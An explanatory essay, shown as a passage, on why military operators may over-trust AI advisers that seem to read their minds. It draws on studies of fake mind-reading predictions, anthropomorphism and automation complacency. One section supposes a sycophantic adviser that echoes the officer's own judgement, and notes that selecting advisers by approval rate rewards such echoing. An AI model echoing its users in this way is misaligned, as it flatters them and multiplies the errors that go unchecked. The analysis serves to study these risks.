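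The researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. They randomly gave half the participants flattering predictions, which described them as rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. The AI version opened with a passage about turning a person's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of their future investments.

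Participants rated each prediction's validity, personalisation and usefulness, and the reliability of its source, from 1 to 7. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate ratings for a reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received flattering predictions. In this group, the AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity. The astrology prediction scored 0.66 points lower, and the one based on personality scored about the same as the AI's. Personalisation was slightly higher than validity, at about 5.3. Reliability was 0.91 points lower than validity, at about 4.2, so people could find a prediction convincing but have less confidence in its source.

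The experiment shows that people will call a prediction valid and personal when it contains no information about them. The 5.10 figure does not by itself mean that they believed too much. They had no way to check a forecast of their future returns, some may well have been rational investors, and no group received a genuine prediction for comparison.

They were less willing to do so when it was unflattering. The negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity, which puts the reference group at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, which reports on the same 238 people, compares the two halves on all four qualities:

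| Quality | How much higher people rated flattering AI predictions |
|---|---|
| Validity | 36% |
| Personalisation | 42% |
| Reliability | 27% |
| Usefulness | 22% |

An early plan flatters the officer indirectly, because it implies that a sophisticated system has reached the same decision she did. She might therefore be more willing to accept it than a plan that contradicted her, although investors reading about their own character are only roughly comparable to an officer reading a plan.

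### Astrology and analytic thinking

Participants who found the astrology or personality predictions more believable also tended to find the AI's more believable. With other characteristics held constant, each extra point of believability for astrology was associated with 0.31 more points for the AI, and each extra point for the personality prediction with 0.46 more. Lee and colleagues interpret this as "rational superstition," in which people believe an AI more through intuition and mental shortcuts than through critical evaluation.

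The wording of the predictions weakens this interpretation. In the published examples, the predictions from the three sources are identical except for the opening and the name of the source. Somebody who considers herself a rational investor might rate all three highly because she agrees with them. Some people also tend to rate everything highly, which would produce a correlation without any superstition.

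Better evidence comes from a separate questionnaire on beliefs such as whether broken mirrors bring bad luck, whether psychics can see the future and whether heaven and hell exist. People who scored 20 points above the average, roughly one standard deviation, rated the validity of the AI prediction about 0.4 points higher. People whose enthusiasm for AI was also roughly one standard deviation above average rated it higher by a similar amount. Both associations are modest, and neither shows that the beliefs or the enthusiasm caused the higher ratings.

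Lee and colleagues also expected analytic thinkers to find the AI predictions more credible than the other two. Their measure of analytic thinking combined answers to questions about how much people enjoy hard thinking with scores on puzzles that invite a wrong answer, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died.

There was no sign that analytic thinking protected people from believing the invented AI predictions. Each extra point on the combined score was associated with a validity rating 0.13 points higher (95 percent confidence interval: -0.01 to 0.26). Higher scorers gave relatively lower ratings for the source's reliability and the prediction's usefulness, but this did little more than cancel the small increase. Self-reported knowledge of AI made no detectable difference either.

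More conscientious people rated the predictions slightly lower. People who were more interested in their future investment behaviour rated them higher, by 0.27 points for each point of interest on a five-point scale. If the same holds for military advice, officers could be especially receptive to predictions about their own decisions, because they care a great deal about those decisions. But their training might make them more careful than the average online volunteer. Lee and colleagues did not study officers.

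### Remembering the hits

After a few weeks with the adviser, the officer will judge it partly by what she remembers. Lee and colleagues describe confirmation bias as the tendency to seek out and remember information that supports what we already believe. If she already thinks the adviser understands her, she may remember the plans that matched her intentions and forget those she closed without reading.

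Suppose the adviser offers an operator 30 plans in a month and 18 of them are what she wanted, a success rate of 60 percent. She remembers two-thirds of those 18 but only a third of the 12 that were wrong. That leaves 12 successes and 4 failures in her memory, so the adviser seems to have been right 75 percent of the time. She may find it even harder to remember the times she wanted a plan and none appeared, because there was nothing on the screen to notice.

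A single striking success can have a similar effect. Ali and colleagues cite research on vividness suggesting that one compelling experience can outweigh a body of scientific evidence. They thought a personal encounter with the scanner might outweigh what the students had learned in Raz's course.

Failures can be vivid too. The officer may remember one wrong plan that covered the radar picture during an emergency for longer than a dozen useful ones. Visible mistakes can lead to algorithm aversion, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Her memory could make the adviser seem better or worse than it is, depending on what she expected of it and how badly its mistakes affected her. The software's log would be a better guide, provided it also records the plans she rejected.

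### The illusion of transparency

The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what one is thinking or feeling. A nervous speaker, for example, may assume that the audience can tell she is nervous when most of them haven't noticed. People are so aware of their own thoughts that they find it hard to imagine how little others can see of those thoughts.

An officer who has spent the last minute planning an intercept might therefore feel that any attentive observer would have noticed her intention. This would make it easier for her to believe that the software had picked up her thoughts. But it could also make the prediction seem less impressive, since nobody is amazed when somebody notices the obvious. So the illusion alone cannot explain why a correct prediction would astonish her.

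A correct prediction could lead an operator to think that the adviser has more information about her reasoning than it does. Suppose a colleague has just phoned to say that a nearby airliner has reported an electrical fault. She still wants the fighters in the air, but only so that their pilots can look at the aircraft. The adviser gives her the intercept plan she expected, and she assumes that the plan takes the call into account. But the adviser has no record of the call and has marked the aircraft as hostile. Because the plan matches her request, she does not tell the adviser about the reported fault, which would have changed its identification of the aircraft.

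This is a conjecture that applies an idea about how people judge human observers to software, which has no access to an officer's face or tone of voice unless designers give it a camera or microphone. The adviser in this case works from her actions on the console, and she could easily make the opposite mistake there and underestimate how much a few clicks reveal.

### Five correct predictions in a row

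A program can predict officers' choices correctly without modelling any of the officers. Armed forces train people to respond to common situations in standard ways, partly so that colleagues can anticipate what they will do. If air-defence officers choose the standard option 80 percent of the time, a program that always suggests that option will be right 80 percent of the time, even if it records nothing about their behaviour.

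The probability that its first five suggestions to an officer are all correct is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

About 33 percent of officers would see the program get its first five suggestions right. If 300 officers used it, that would be about 98 people, and some might tell their colleagues that the software always knows what they want. Over 20 requests, an officer has about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one run of five correct suggestions.

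These figures assume that all officers are equally predictable and that each choice is independent of the last. If half the officers choose the standard option 95 percent of the time and the other half choose it 65 percent of the time, the average is still 80 percent. But 77 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second would see five correct suggestions at the start, which is about 44 percent of all officers. The officers who follow standard procedure most closely would be the most likely to feel that the program could read their minds.

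Five correct predictions in a row are still some evidence that the program models the officer. Suppose a program that models her predicts 90 percent of her requests correctly. It has a 59 percent chance of getting five in a row right, compared with 33 percent for the fixed program. If she started out thinking the two were equally likely, the run should raise her estimate that the program models her from 50 to about 64 percent.

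Her unusual requests would tell her much more. The table shows how many of 100 requests each program might predict correctly if 80 were standard:

| Program | Standard requests (80) | Unusual requests (20) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests the standard option | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Models the officer | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The totals are fairly close, and the fixed program does slightly better on standard requests. An officer who had seen only quiet, routine watches might prefer it. But the fixed program can never predict an unusual request, so one correct prediction of an unusual request would rule that program out.

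Some software predicts people well. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* describes a study in which widely available language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, predicted people's personality, key behaviours and daily emotions at least as accurately as the people closest to them did. An officer who says her adviser knows her well may therefore be right. She would be wrong only if she thought it had read her mind, because it had learned from what she typed and did.

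### From students to officers

Unlike military operators, the participants in these experiments were mostly students or volunteers recruited online. They spent little time with the machine and had little at stake. The magicians also made sure that the machine's demonstrations worked. An officer may use an adviser for months and see many of its mistakes, which should make mind-reading harder to believe.

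The researchers also told participants outright that the scanners could read minds. Few officers will hear this about their software, so most would have to come up with the idea themselves. We therefore cannot use the 76 percent who believed in the hair-dryer scanner to estimate how many operators would believe the same of an adviser. An officer might form a weaker belief, such as that the system understands her, which the experiments did not measure.

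An officer, however, may have stronger reasons than the students to defer. Her service issued the adviser, presumably after testing it, and she usually has neither the time nor the access to test it herself. Trusting an institution that checks its equipment is often sensible, but she might assume its approval covers more than the tests did.

A project at Lund University in Sweden may provide more evidence on how people respond to machines that seem to read minds. It will pair magic tricks with non-working EEG caps and fake software to study how people experience the illusion and how it changes their beliefs about technology (Tompkins, 2025, *Genuine Fake Technology*).

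Most of the existing experiments measured beliefs and feelings, so they provide little evidence about reliance. Lee and colleagues presented their predictions after the investment game was over, and nobody had to stake money on them. Olson and Cyr measured behaviour, and found that participants' attitudes changed but their donations did not change to match. An officer could likewise say that her adviser seems to read her mind and still check the flight plans every time.

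People may feel more influenced by an AI without trusting it more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment on decisions made with personalised AI advice. When the AI used context about the participants, their average rating of how strongly it had affected their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20. The researchers detected no change in how intelligent participants thought the AI was, how right they thought its advice was, or how much they trusted its performance.

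## Why being understood is mistaken for being well advised

After a few weeks, the officer might reason that the adviser knew what she wanted, so it understands her, so it understands the situation, so its advice is sound. Few people would spell this argument out. Each "so" adds a claim that the previous one does not establish. Even if each step were right 90 percent of the time, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the middle step is probably right much less than 90 percent of the time.

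### Predicting her and understanding her

To understand the officer, the adviser would need something like theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends. That includes why she wants the fighters in the air, what she thinks the aircraft is and what would change her mind. A program that always suggests the standard response may predict most of her requests without representing any of this.

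Software that stores facts about its users can still misread them. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an assistant for students on an online computer science degree at Georgia Tech. It reads students' introductory posts, extracts their hobbies, locations and academic interests, and suggests classmates who share them. It has served more than 11,000 people over ten semesters, and they have often asked for corrections. In one example, a student writes that she is a researcher in Atlanta who was born in Seoul, and the software records Seoul as her current location. The student can spot this mistake from the recommendations. If a tactical adviser misjudges why an officer wants a plan, the mistake may never be noticed, because the plan could still match her request.

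Some language models do well on tests of theory of mind. Yongsatianchot, also writing in Alon and colleagues' volume, gave several OpenAI models a story in which a girl puts an object in the blue one of four containers and leaves. While she is away, her sister moves the object and rearranges the containers. The models had to estimate how likely the girl was to look first in each container. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of almost 100 percent in every version of the story, including those that revealed where the object really was. Adults who took a similar test in 2007 gave too much weight to the object's true location if they knew it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse.

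The first step of the officer's argument may therefore be at least partly right for some advisers. Researchers still dispute whether high scores on such tests reflect an understanding of other minds or only skilful text prediction. Yongsatianchot adds that a model without human biases may predict real people poorly, because they have such biases.

### Knowing what she believes

In two of the three versions of the container story, the model's input included exactly where the object had gone. The adviser has no such information about the identity of the unidentified aircraft, so even a perfect account of the officer's beliefs would not show whether she is right.

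It is safer to infer "he understands the situation" from "he knows what I want" when the adviser is a person. Suppose a lieutenant hands the officer an intercept plan before she asks for one. He probably looked at the same radar picture and asked himself what he would do in her place. He had to assess the aircraft to predict her request, so his prediction is some evidence that he assessed it competently. It would be much weaker evidence if he had served with her for years and knew that she always sends the fighters. The AI adviser is more like a lieutenant who knows her habits, because it works from her clicks and past choices.

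An officer used to judging colleagues could easily judge software the same way. The philosopher Páez (2020) warns against this in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*. He notes that people trust each other because of honesty, competence and similar values, which they infer from the intentions and beliefs they attribute to the other person. He separates cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of someone's reliability, from emotional trust, which grows out of the feelings an interaction produces.

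When an AI adviser offers a plan early, the officer may feel that it shares her goals. Shared values are a good reason to trust a colleague's motives but a poor reason to trust his reading of a radar track, because a loyal lieutenant can be bad at identifying aircraft. The officer makes a similar mistake if she treats the feeling of being understood as evidence that the adviser is reliable.

### Good information, poor advice

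An adviser may have an accurate picture of the battle and still recommend the wrong plan because it fits the officer's habits. Suppose it has correctly identified an aircraft as hostile and has accurate data on the position and fuel of the officer's two fighters. One fighter would be enough for the intercept, and the other should stay to protect the base. But the officer's profile records that she prefers to send two, so the adviser assigns both, leaving neither to protect the base.

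Developers could unintentionally encourage this mistake if they judged an adviser by how often officers approve its plans. Suppose an officer's preferred plan is the best one in 70 of 100 situations. An adviser that always offers her preferred plan gets all 100 plans approved, and 70 of them are the best available. A second adviser always offers the best plan, which surprises her in 30 cases, and she approves half of those. A developer who compared approval rates would choose the first adviser, with 100 percent approval against 85 percent, although the second leads the officer to the best plan 85 times instead of 70.

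### Whether a perceived mind raises trust

The officer's argument may seem more convincing if she thinks of the adviser as having a mind. Páez reviewed the evidence for this in two stages. He asked whether people really attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to machines, which he calls "robot mindreading", and then whether doing so makes them trust the machines more. (This is the reverse of a mind-reading attribution, where the machine seems to read the person.)

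Páez found the evidence on the first question unimpressive. Many studies ask people whether a robot has intentions, and participants may take the idea from the question. Brain imaging avoids that problem, but its results are hard to interpret. One study he cites found that more human-like machines produced more activity in regions linked to inferring other people's intentions. In another, the brains of people playing rock-paper-scissors responded differently depending on whether they believed their opponent was a human or a machine. Interpreting both results requires assuming that activity in these regions shows a person thinking about another mind, when it might reflect some other kind of reasoning.

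Páez's discussion of trust relies mainly on a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of studies of trust between people and robots. The robot's characteristics, above all its performance, had the largest influence on trust. People's attitudes to robots had a small influence, but Hancock and colleagues found few studies of them and called for more. Páez concludes that the evidence for a link between perceiving a mind in a machine and trusting it is "quite thin".

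Páez wrote before millions of people began talking to chatbots. In a survey of 300 US residents by Colombatto and Fleming, published in 2024, 67 percent attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. Zaman and Hale cite this result in the volume by Alon and colleagues and suggest that people who credit an AI with mental states might rely too much on its advice. In their view, believing that an AI can infer their thoughts leads people to see it as more human-like, which in turn strengthens that belief.

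Zaman and Hale also divide what people mean by a mind into experience, which covers feelings and subjective awareness, and intelligence, which covers abilities such as reasoning and planning. An officer has reason to accept an intercept plan if she thinks her adviser reasons well, but not merely because she thinks it can feel afraid. An experiment that measured only belief in machine consciousness could therefore miss an effect of perceived intelligence on trust.

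Zaman and Hale's paper is a plan for a study and reports no results. Each participant will debate civic issues, such as climate change, in five sessions with either an AI or a trained human who follows a script. They will vary whether the AI remembers earlier sessions and whether it tends to agree. After every session, participants will rate their partner's theory of mind, mental states and consciousness. The researchers will look for a "tipping point", a session at which the ratings jump instead of rising gradually. They predict that people who feel their partner is tracking and adapting to their views will attribute a mind to it sooner.

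If they are right, the study would support an early link in the chain, that feeling understood leads people to perceive a mind. It would be weaker evidence about trust, because the measures they describe cover beliefs about the partner, not whether people follow its bad advice. Participants also will not know during a session whether they are talking to a human or an AI, whereas an officer knows that her adviser is software. The *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment gives some reason to expect that perceiving a mind and trusting it will not always go together, since personal context made people feel more influenced by an AI without detectably raising their trust in it.

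### Anthropomorphism on the battlefield

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human mental states or character to nonhuman things, will play a critical role when soldiers and AI work together in tactical operations. Johnson starts from a psychological theory that attributes this habit to three causes. People know much more about humans than about machines, so human explanations come to mind first. They look harder for such explanations when they want to reduce uncertainty and control their surroundings. And people who lack company tend to treat other things as human.

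Military operations could strengthen all three. Johnson expects soldiers to be most prone to anthropomorphism when a machine has features that invite comparison with a person, when their survival depends on a cohesive team, and when they feel isolated or threatened. Machine learning should add to this tendency, because its workings are hard to follow and soldiers have strong reasons to want to understand them. The air-defence officer fits this description fairly well, since she cannot see the adviser's calculation and has four minutes to decide. She can explain its advice more quickly by thinking "It knew I would want to intercept" than by working through likelihoods and thresholds.

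Designers may encourage the officer to see an AI adviser as a person. Johnson notes that developers deliberately give systems human-like qualities to help users cope with too much information and to build trust and cooperation. He also argues that AI in a military team must correctly identify what its human colleagues intend. That ability would make an adviser more useful to the officer, but it would also make the adviser seem more like a person.

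Páez worries that this kind of design hides how a machine works. Suppose the adviser presents its plan with the message "I thought you would want to move quickly." The officer understands this at once, but she can't learn from it why the plan appeared. "Offered because you checked fuel and distance" is less friendly but much more informative. Two British research councils drew up principles for robotics that allow a machine to give an impression of real intelligence, provided that its users can find out what it really is. The friendlier message would meet that standard only if the officer could easily see the more informative one as well.

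Johnson relies mostly on civilian research because few unclassified military studies exist, and he describes much of his discussion as conceptual and speculative. Several of his examples, including drones that fly in formation with piloted jets and AI pilots that beat human F-16 pilots in simulated dogfights, are more like teammates than a tactical adviser is. An adviser that displays plans on a console has no body and does not fight beside anyone, although one that writes fluent sentences still has something in common with a person.

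A sceptic could reply that soldiers know software has no mind. Páez writes that, in most cases, people are plainly aware that a robot has no desires or consciousness, and they talk about its intentions because this is a convenient way to predict what it will do. Zaman and Hale cite research in which impressions of an AI as human-like tended to collapse when people learned in advance what it was.

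The survey on ChatGPT suggests that people are less clear about this than Páez supposed. But even an officer who is clear about it could over-trust the adviser, because her reasoning does not depend on the adviser having a mind. She can conclude that software that models her extremely well must also be right about the aircraft. Reminding her that the software has no feelings would not correct that conclusion.

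The other reply is that performance matters more to trust than human likeness, as Hancock and colleagues found in their meta-analysis. If so, an adviser that keeps misidentifying aircraft will lose the officer's trust however human it seems. Performance cannot be the whole explanation, since Páez also cites research in which patients were reluctant to use medical AI even when it outperformed doctors. Still, the meta-analysis is better evidence for the importance of performance than anything Johnson offers for a large effect of anthropomorphism on trust.

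Even if an officer's trust follows the adviser's performance, she may still overtrust it, because she can judge only the performance she sees. In a week she might receive 40 plans and know immediately whether each was what she wanted, but learn the true identity of only five of the aircraft, some of them days later. Her trust would then mostly follow the adviser's success in predicting what she wanted. Páez argues that people trust a machine for its overall performance more than for individual decisions. An officer who does this has what Lee and See call low functional specificity, and the 35 plans she could judge only by whether they matched her wishes will also raise her trust in the adviser's identifications.

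On this account, an officer can come to overtrust an AI adviser without thinking of it as human. This can happen when the officer gets steady feedback on whether the adviser understood their intentions but very little on whether its advice was good. Johnson may be right that soldiers will treat their machines as human, and this may make overtrust worse.

Páez also argues that the effect may not last, because the sense of understanding that comes from attributing mental states to a machine can disappear quickly when the machine does something unexpected. An officer whose adviser suddenly proposes sending both fighters the wrong way will probably stop feeling understood. But if she wrongly believes that an airliner is hostile and the adviser marks it as hostile too, its serious mistake is what she expected and looks to her like agreement.

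### What agreement is worth

Suppose the officer judges an aircraft hostile before seeing the adviser's label, and her judgments of aircraft like this one are right 70 percent of the time. She then sees that the adviser has also labeled it hostile. How much more confident she should be depends on where that label came from.

If the operator labels 70 percent of aircraft correctly, the adviser labels 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 aircraft both will label about 56 correctly (100 × 0.7 × 0.8) and about 6 incorrectly (100 × 0.3 × 0.2). They also agree when both are wrong, because the only labels are "hostile" and "harmless". They therefore agree on about 62 aircraft, and she is right on 56 of those, so the adviser's agreement raises the chance that her label is correct from 70 percent to about 90 percent.

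Suppose an operator classifies 100 aircraft and gets 30 wrong. An adviser that only echoes her will agree with all 100 classifications, so her accuracy will stay at 70 percent. An adviser might echo her because it is sycophantic, or because its design treats her request for an intercept as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

A partial echo falls in between. Suppose the adviser echoes her on a random half of the aircraft and independently assesses the rest. In the echoed half, they agree on all 50 aircraft and she is right on 35 of them. In the other half, they agree on 31 and she is right on 28 of those. So she is right on 63 of the 81 aircraft on which they agree, or 78 percent.

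| Adviser | Aircraft on which they agree, out of 100 | How often she is right when they agree | Aircraft both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62 | 90% | 6 |
| Echoes half the time | 81 | 78% | 18 |
| Always echoes | 100 | 70% | 30 |

An officer who treats every agreement as an independent second opinion will be 90 percent confident in all three cases, which is about 12 percentage points too high with the partial echo and 20 too high with the full one.

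The last column shows the harm this could do. Suppose she investigates every disagreement and always discovers the truth. The only mistakes left are those she shares with the adviser, because nothing prompts her to check them. An adviser that echoes her half the time triples these mistakes, from 6 to 18. It also halves the disagreements she has to investigate, from 38 to 19, so she may well find the worse adviser more pleasant to work with.

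Even if the operator knew the adviser's true accuracy, she would also need to know how often the two of them are wrong about the same aircraft to judge how much their agreement means. The partial echo is right 75 percent of the time overall, 70 percent when it echoes her and 80 percent when it doesn't. If she knew the overall figure but assumed that the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to hers, she would calculate that she was 88 percent likely to be right when they agreed. The correct figure is still 78 percent.

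When an adviser that sometimes echoes the officer disagrees with her, its objection is as informative as an independent adviser's, because it must come from the adviser's own assessment. With either adviser, the officer is right in only about 37 percent of disagreements. An officer who discovers that her adviser tends to agree with her should therefore give its agreement less weight and take its objections seriously.

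She could look for signs of an echo in the adviser's log. With overall accuracies of 70 and 80 percent, their judgements should agree on about 62 aircraft in 100 if they are independent, so agreement on 81 would be suspicious. It would not be proof, because some aircraft are easy for everyone. If both always got 40 easy aircraft right and made unrelated mistakes on the other 60, they would agree on 70 without any echo, even with the same overall accuracies.

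The calculation also assumes that she made up her mind first. An adviser that anticipates her may show its plan while she is still undecided, and she might adopt its label. They would then agree every time, but she would be right only 80 percent of the time, the same as the adviser. If she remembered the judgement as her own, she could count the same opinion twice and put the chance that the label is right at 90 percent.

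An adviser that never echoes anyone may still rely on the same sources as the officer and so make the same mistakes. Suppose that an error in the radar data misleads them both about 10 aircraft in every 100, and that their other mistakes are unrelated. If their overall accuracies are still 70 and 80 percent, then when they agree, she will be right about 84 percent of the time instead of 90.

The same problem arises when several advisers run on one model. If two advisers, each right 80 percent of the time, independently agreed with the officer, she would be right about 97 percent of the time. If the second is a copy of the first and receives the same data, its agreement adds nothing, and her chance of being right stays at 90 percent. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes this "algorithmic monoculture" as one of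 three ways in which AI can erode a commander's judgement. It argues that monoculture reduces the diversity of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses.

### When anticipation is a fair sign of competence

For some tasks, the adviser's job is mostly to give the officer what she wants. If she is about to look up the nearest airfield's radio frequency and the adviser displays it first, that helps her, provided the frequency is correct. The same goes for rearranging a map or bringing up a fuel gauge. She is the best judge of what information she needs at that moment, so an adviser that regularly anticipates it deserves her trust for that function.

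Anticipation can also be evidence that the adviser understands the battle, if it could not have made the prediction otherwise. The plan that appeared after the officer had checked fuel and distance is not such evidence, because the adviser could have produced it from her clicks alone. Suppose instead that she is about to check whether the unidentified aircraft could be a delayed airliner. Before she touches the console, the adviser reports that the aircraft is on the route of such a flight, and the report proves correct. The adviser cannot have got this from her behaviour. It must have compared the radar track with the flight plans, which is the kind of work she needs it to do well.

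Developers could test whether the adviser's predictions depend on the radar data by replaying past watches with that data scrambled and the officer's clicks intact. If the adviser still predicted her requests equally well, its success on real watches would not be evidence that it can read a radar track. If its predictions became much worse, they must have depended on the situation as well as on her clicks.

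An adviser that recognises an operator's plan and objects to it gives her a different sort of evidence. It might point out that she seems to be preparing an intercept and that an airliner is due on that route. The objection may be wrong, and an adviser that objected to everything would be useless. But an adviser that sometimes objects is at least not just repeating her own view, and she can check whether its objections turn out to be right.

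A good prediction component may still be a sign of good engineering elsewhere, but only a weak one. Suppose the officer thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a good identifier, which identifies 90 percent of aircraft correctly, or a mediocre one, which identifies 60 percent correctly. Suppose also that good identifiers are built by slightly better engineers and predict 80 percent of her requests correctly, while mediocre ones predict 75 percent. One correct prediction should raise her estimate that she has a good identifier from 50 to 52 percent, and ten in a row should raise it from 50 to 66 percent. Just two correct identifications, each confirmed by somebody who checked the aircraft, would raise it from 50 to 69 percent.

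## How operators stop checking a reliable system

The best evidence of an adviser's reliability is a record of identifications that somebody has confirmed. The officer adds to that record only when she checks an identification, which takes time she could spend on something else. Checking seems less useful to her as the adviser is right more often.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the officer needs one minute to compare a label with the day's flight plans, and the comparison reveals 80 percent of wrong labels. If one label in ten is wrong, she finds a mistake every 12.5 minutes of checking on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, she finds one every 125 minutes. In those two hours she could have answered the radio, followed other aircraft or worked out when the fighters need to refuel.

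She does not know the true error rate, so she has to estimate it from experience. Suppose she starts with no idea of it and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If she then sees n correct labels and no wrong ones, the chance that the next label is wrong is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next label is wrong is 10 percent after 8 correct labels and 1 percent after 98. Each correct label lowers this estimate and so reduces the expected benefit of checking the next one, although the ninetieth lowers the estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

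The formula assumes that she learns whether each label was right. An officer who checks only some of them may, without thinking about it, count the rest as correct. Suppose the adviser labels 200 aircraft in a week and gets 10 wrong, and that a check always exposes a wrong label:

| Labels she checks | Wrong labels she finds, on average | Error rate if she counts unchecked labels as correct |
|---|---|---|
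| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 40 | 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25% |

Suppose an operator checks a random 40 of an adviser's 200 labels and finds two mistakes. She could estimate the adviser's error rate by dividing two by 40, which gives 5%. If she divides by all 200 instead, she gets 1% and has a reason to check fewer labels the following week. She will then probably find even fewer mistakes, so her trust can keep rising while the adviser's performance stays the same.

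Some mistakes come to light without a check, such as when fighter pilots reach a "hostile" aircraft and report that it is an airliner. Other mistakes are never discovered, such as when the adviser marks a hostile reconnaissance aircraft as harmless and the aircraft flies home. The officer may then remember the label as another success.

### A model of divided attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and combined their results in a model. The model begins with complacency potential, their term for a person's readiness to leave an automated system unwatched. This depends partly on the person's general attitudes and partly on their experience of the system, including how reliable and consistent it has been.

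When people have other work to do, their complacency potential affects how they divide their attention. The officer may be talking to a pilot and following six aircraft by hand while the adviser labels the rest. If she neglects the pilot, he will call again, but the adviser will keep labeling aircraft whether or not she checks it. So she spends less time checking the adviser. She may not open the flight plans, or she may open them and fail to take in that an airliner is due.

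When the adviser is right, the operator becomes a little more willing to leave it unchecked. If it is wrong and she finds out, she becomes less willing and goes back to checking. This feedback loop in the model mostly leads her to check less, because she has many uneventful hours with a reliable adviser for every correction. The result can be an error of either omission or commission.

Eye tracking provides some evidence for this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes studies in which operators who missed an automated system's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. Two other teams moved that display to the centre of the screen to prevent complacency, but this did not help. People can evidently look at a display without attending to it. An adviser's log of which pages the officer opened could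 therefore overstate how much she checked.

Merritt and colleagues also tried to measure complacency potential with an online questionnaire, which 475 people completed. Those who thought it important to monitor automation while busy tended to be less complacent in imagined scenarios (correlation of -0.42). People's attitudes to using automation to lighten their workload were not significantly related to complacency. Participants only reported how often they would check, so their answers may reflect their intentions more than their behaviour.

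An operator may become complacent without any conscious belief about the system. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a connectionist computer simulation, which models the mind as a network of simple units. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of changes in a system's reliability. This suggests that ordinary learning could produce much of the complacency, though it does not prove that people work the same way.

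### Constant and changing reliability

The first experiments to show that complacency harms performance used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

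For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse than the alternating group at catching malfunctions the routine missed. When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, participants caught these malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

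People could see the failures when monitoring was their only task, but they missed them when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. This is the main reason for describing complacency as a problem of attention.

People whose automation alternated between low and high reliability caught more failures than the constant-reliability groups taken together. This result is harder to interpret, but the changes themselves seem to have kept people watching. If people had responded only to average reliability, the alternating group should have caught more failures than the group with constantly high reliability and fewer than the group with constantly low reliability. An officer whose adviser performs steadily for weeks would have no such changes to keep them watching.

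Results from other fields are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on partly automated cars as mixed, although some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

### Following an aid against the gauges

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports an experiment on how people respond when an automated aid gives them wrong instructions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red.

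Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other half flew without an aid.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59 percent.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

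Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) thought the gap in performance "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The figures for wrong instructions in the table come from subtracting the other events from the total:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
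| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost them about 6 where it failed, which is a net benefit if every event matters equally. But the students would have been better off without it if a mistake on the 12 faulty events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the others. Sending armed fighters against an airliner does far more harm than being slow to look up a radio frequency, so an adviser could improve an officer's average performance and still be dangerous.

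The students estimated afterwards that the aid had announced about 81 percent of events, when it had announced 94 percent. By that measure they under-trusted it, yet they still failed to check its work, so operators can become complacent without overtrusting a system.

Another result of the experiment fits the attentional model less well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved. Skitka found no significant improvement, and both groups rated the work equally difficult. Perhaps the aided students made less effort, although they did not say so when asked.

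Students who reported in a questionnaire that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). Students who thought the aid had given wrong instructions more often tended to follow wrong instructions less often (a correlation of -0.44). The obvious interpretation is that students who checked noticed more of the aid's mistakes and so followed fewer. Skitka's text gives the opposite interpretation, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, so this result should be treated with caution.

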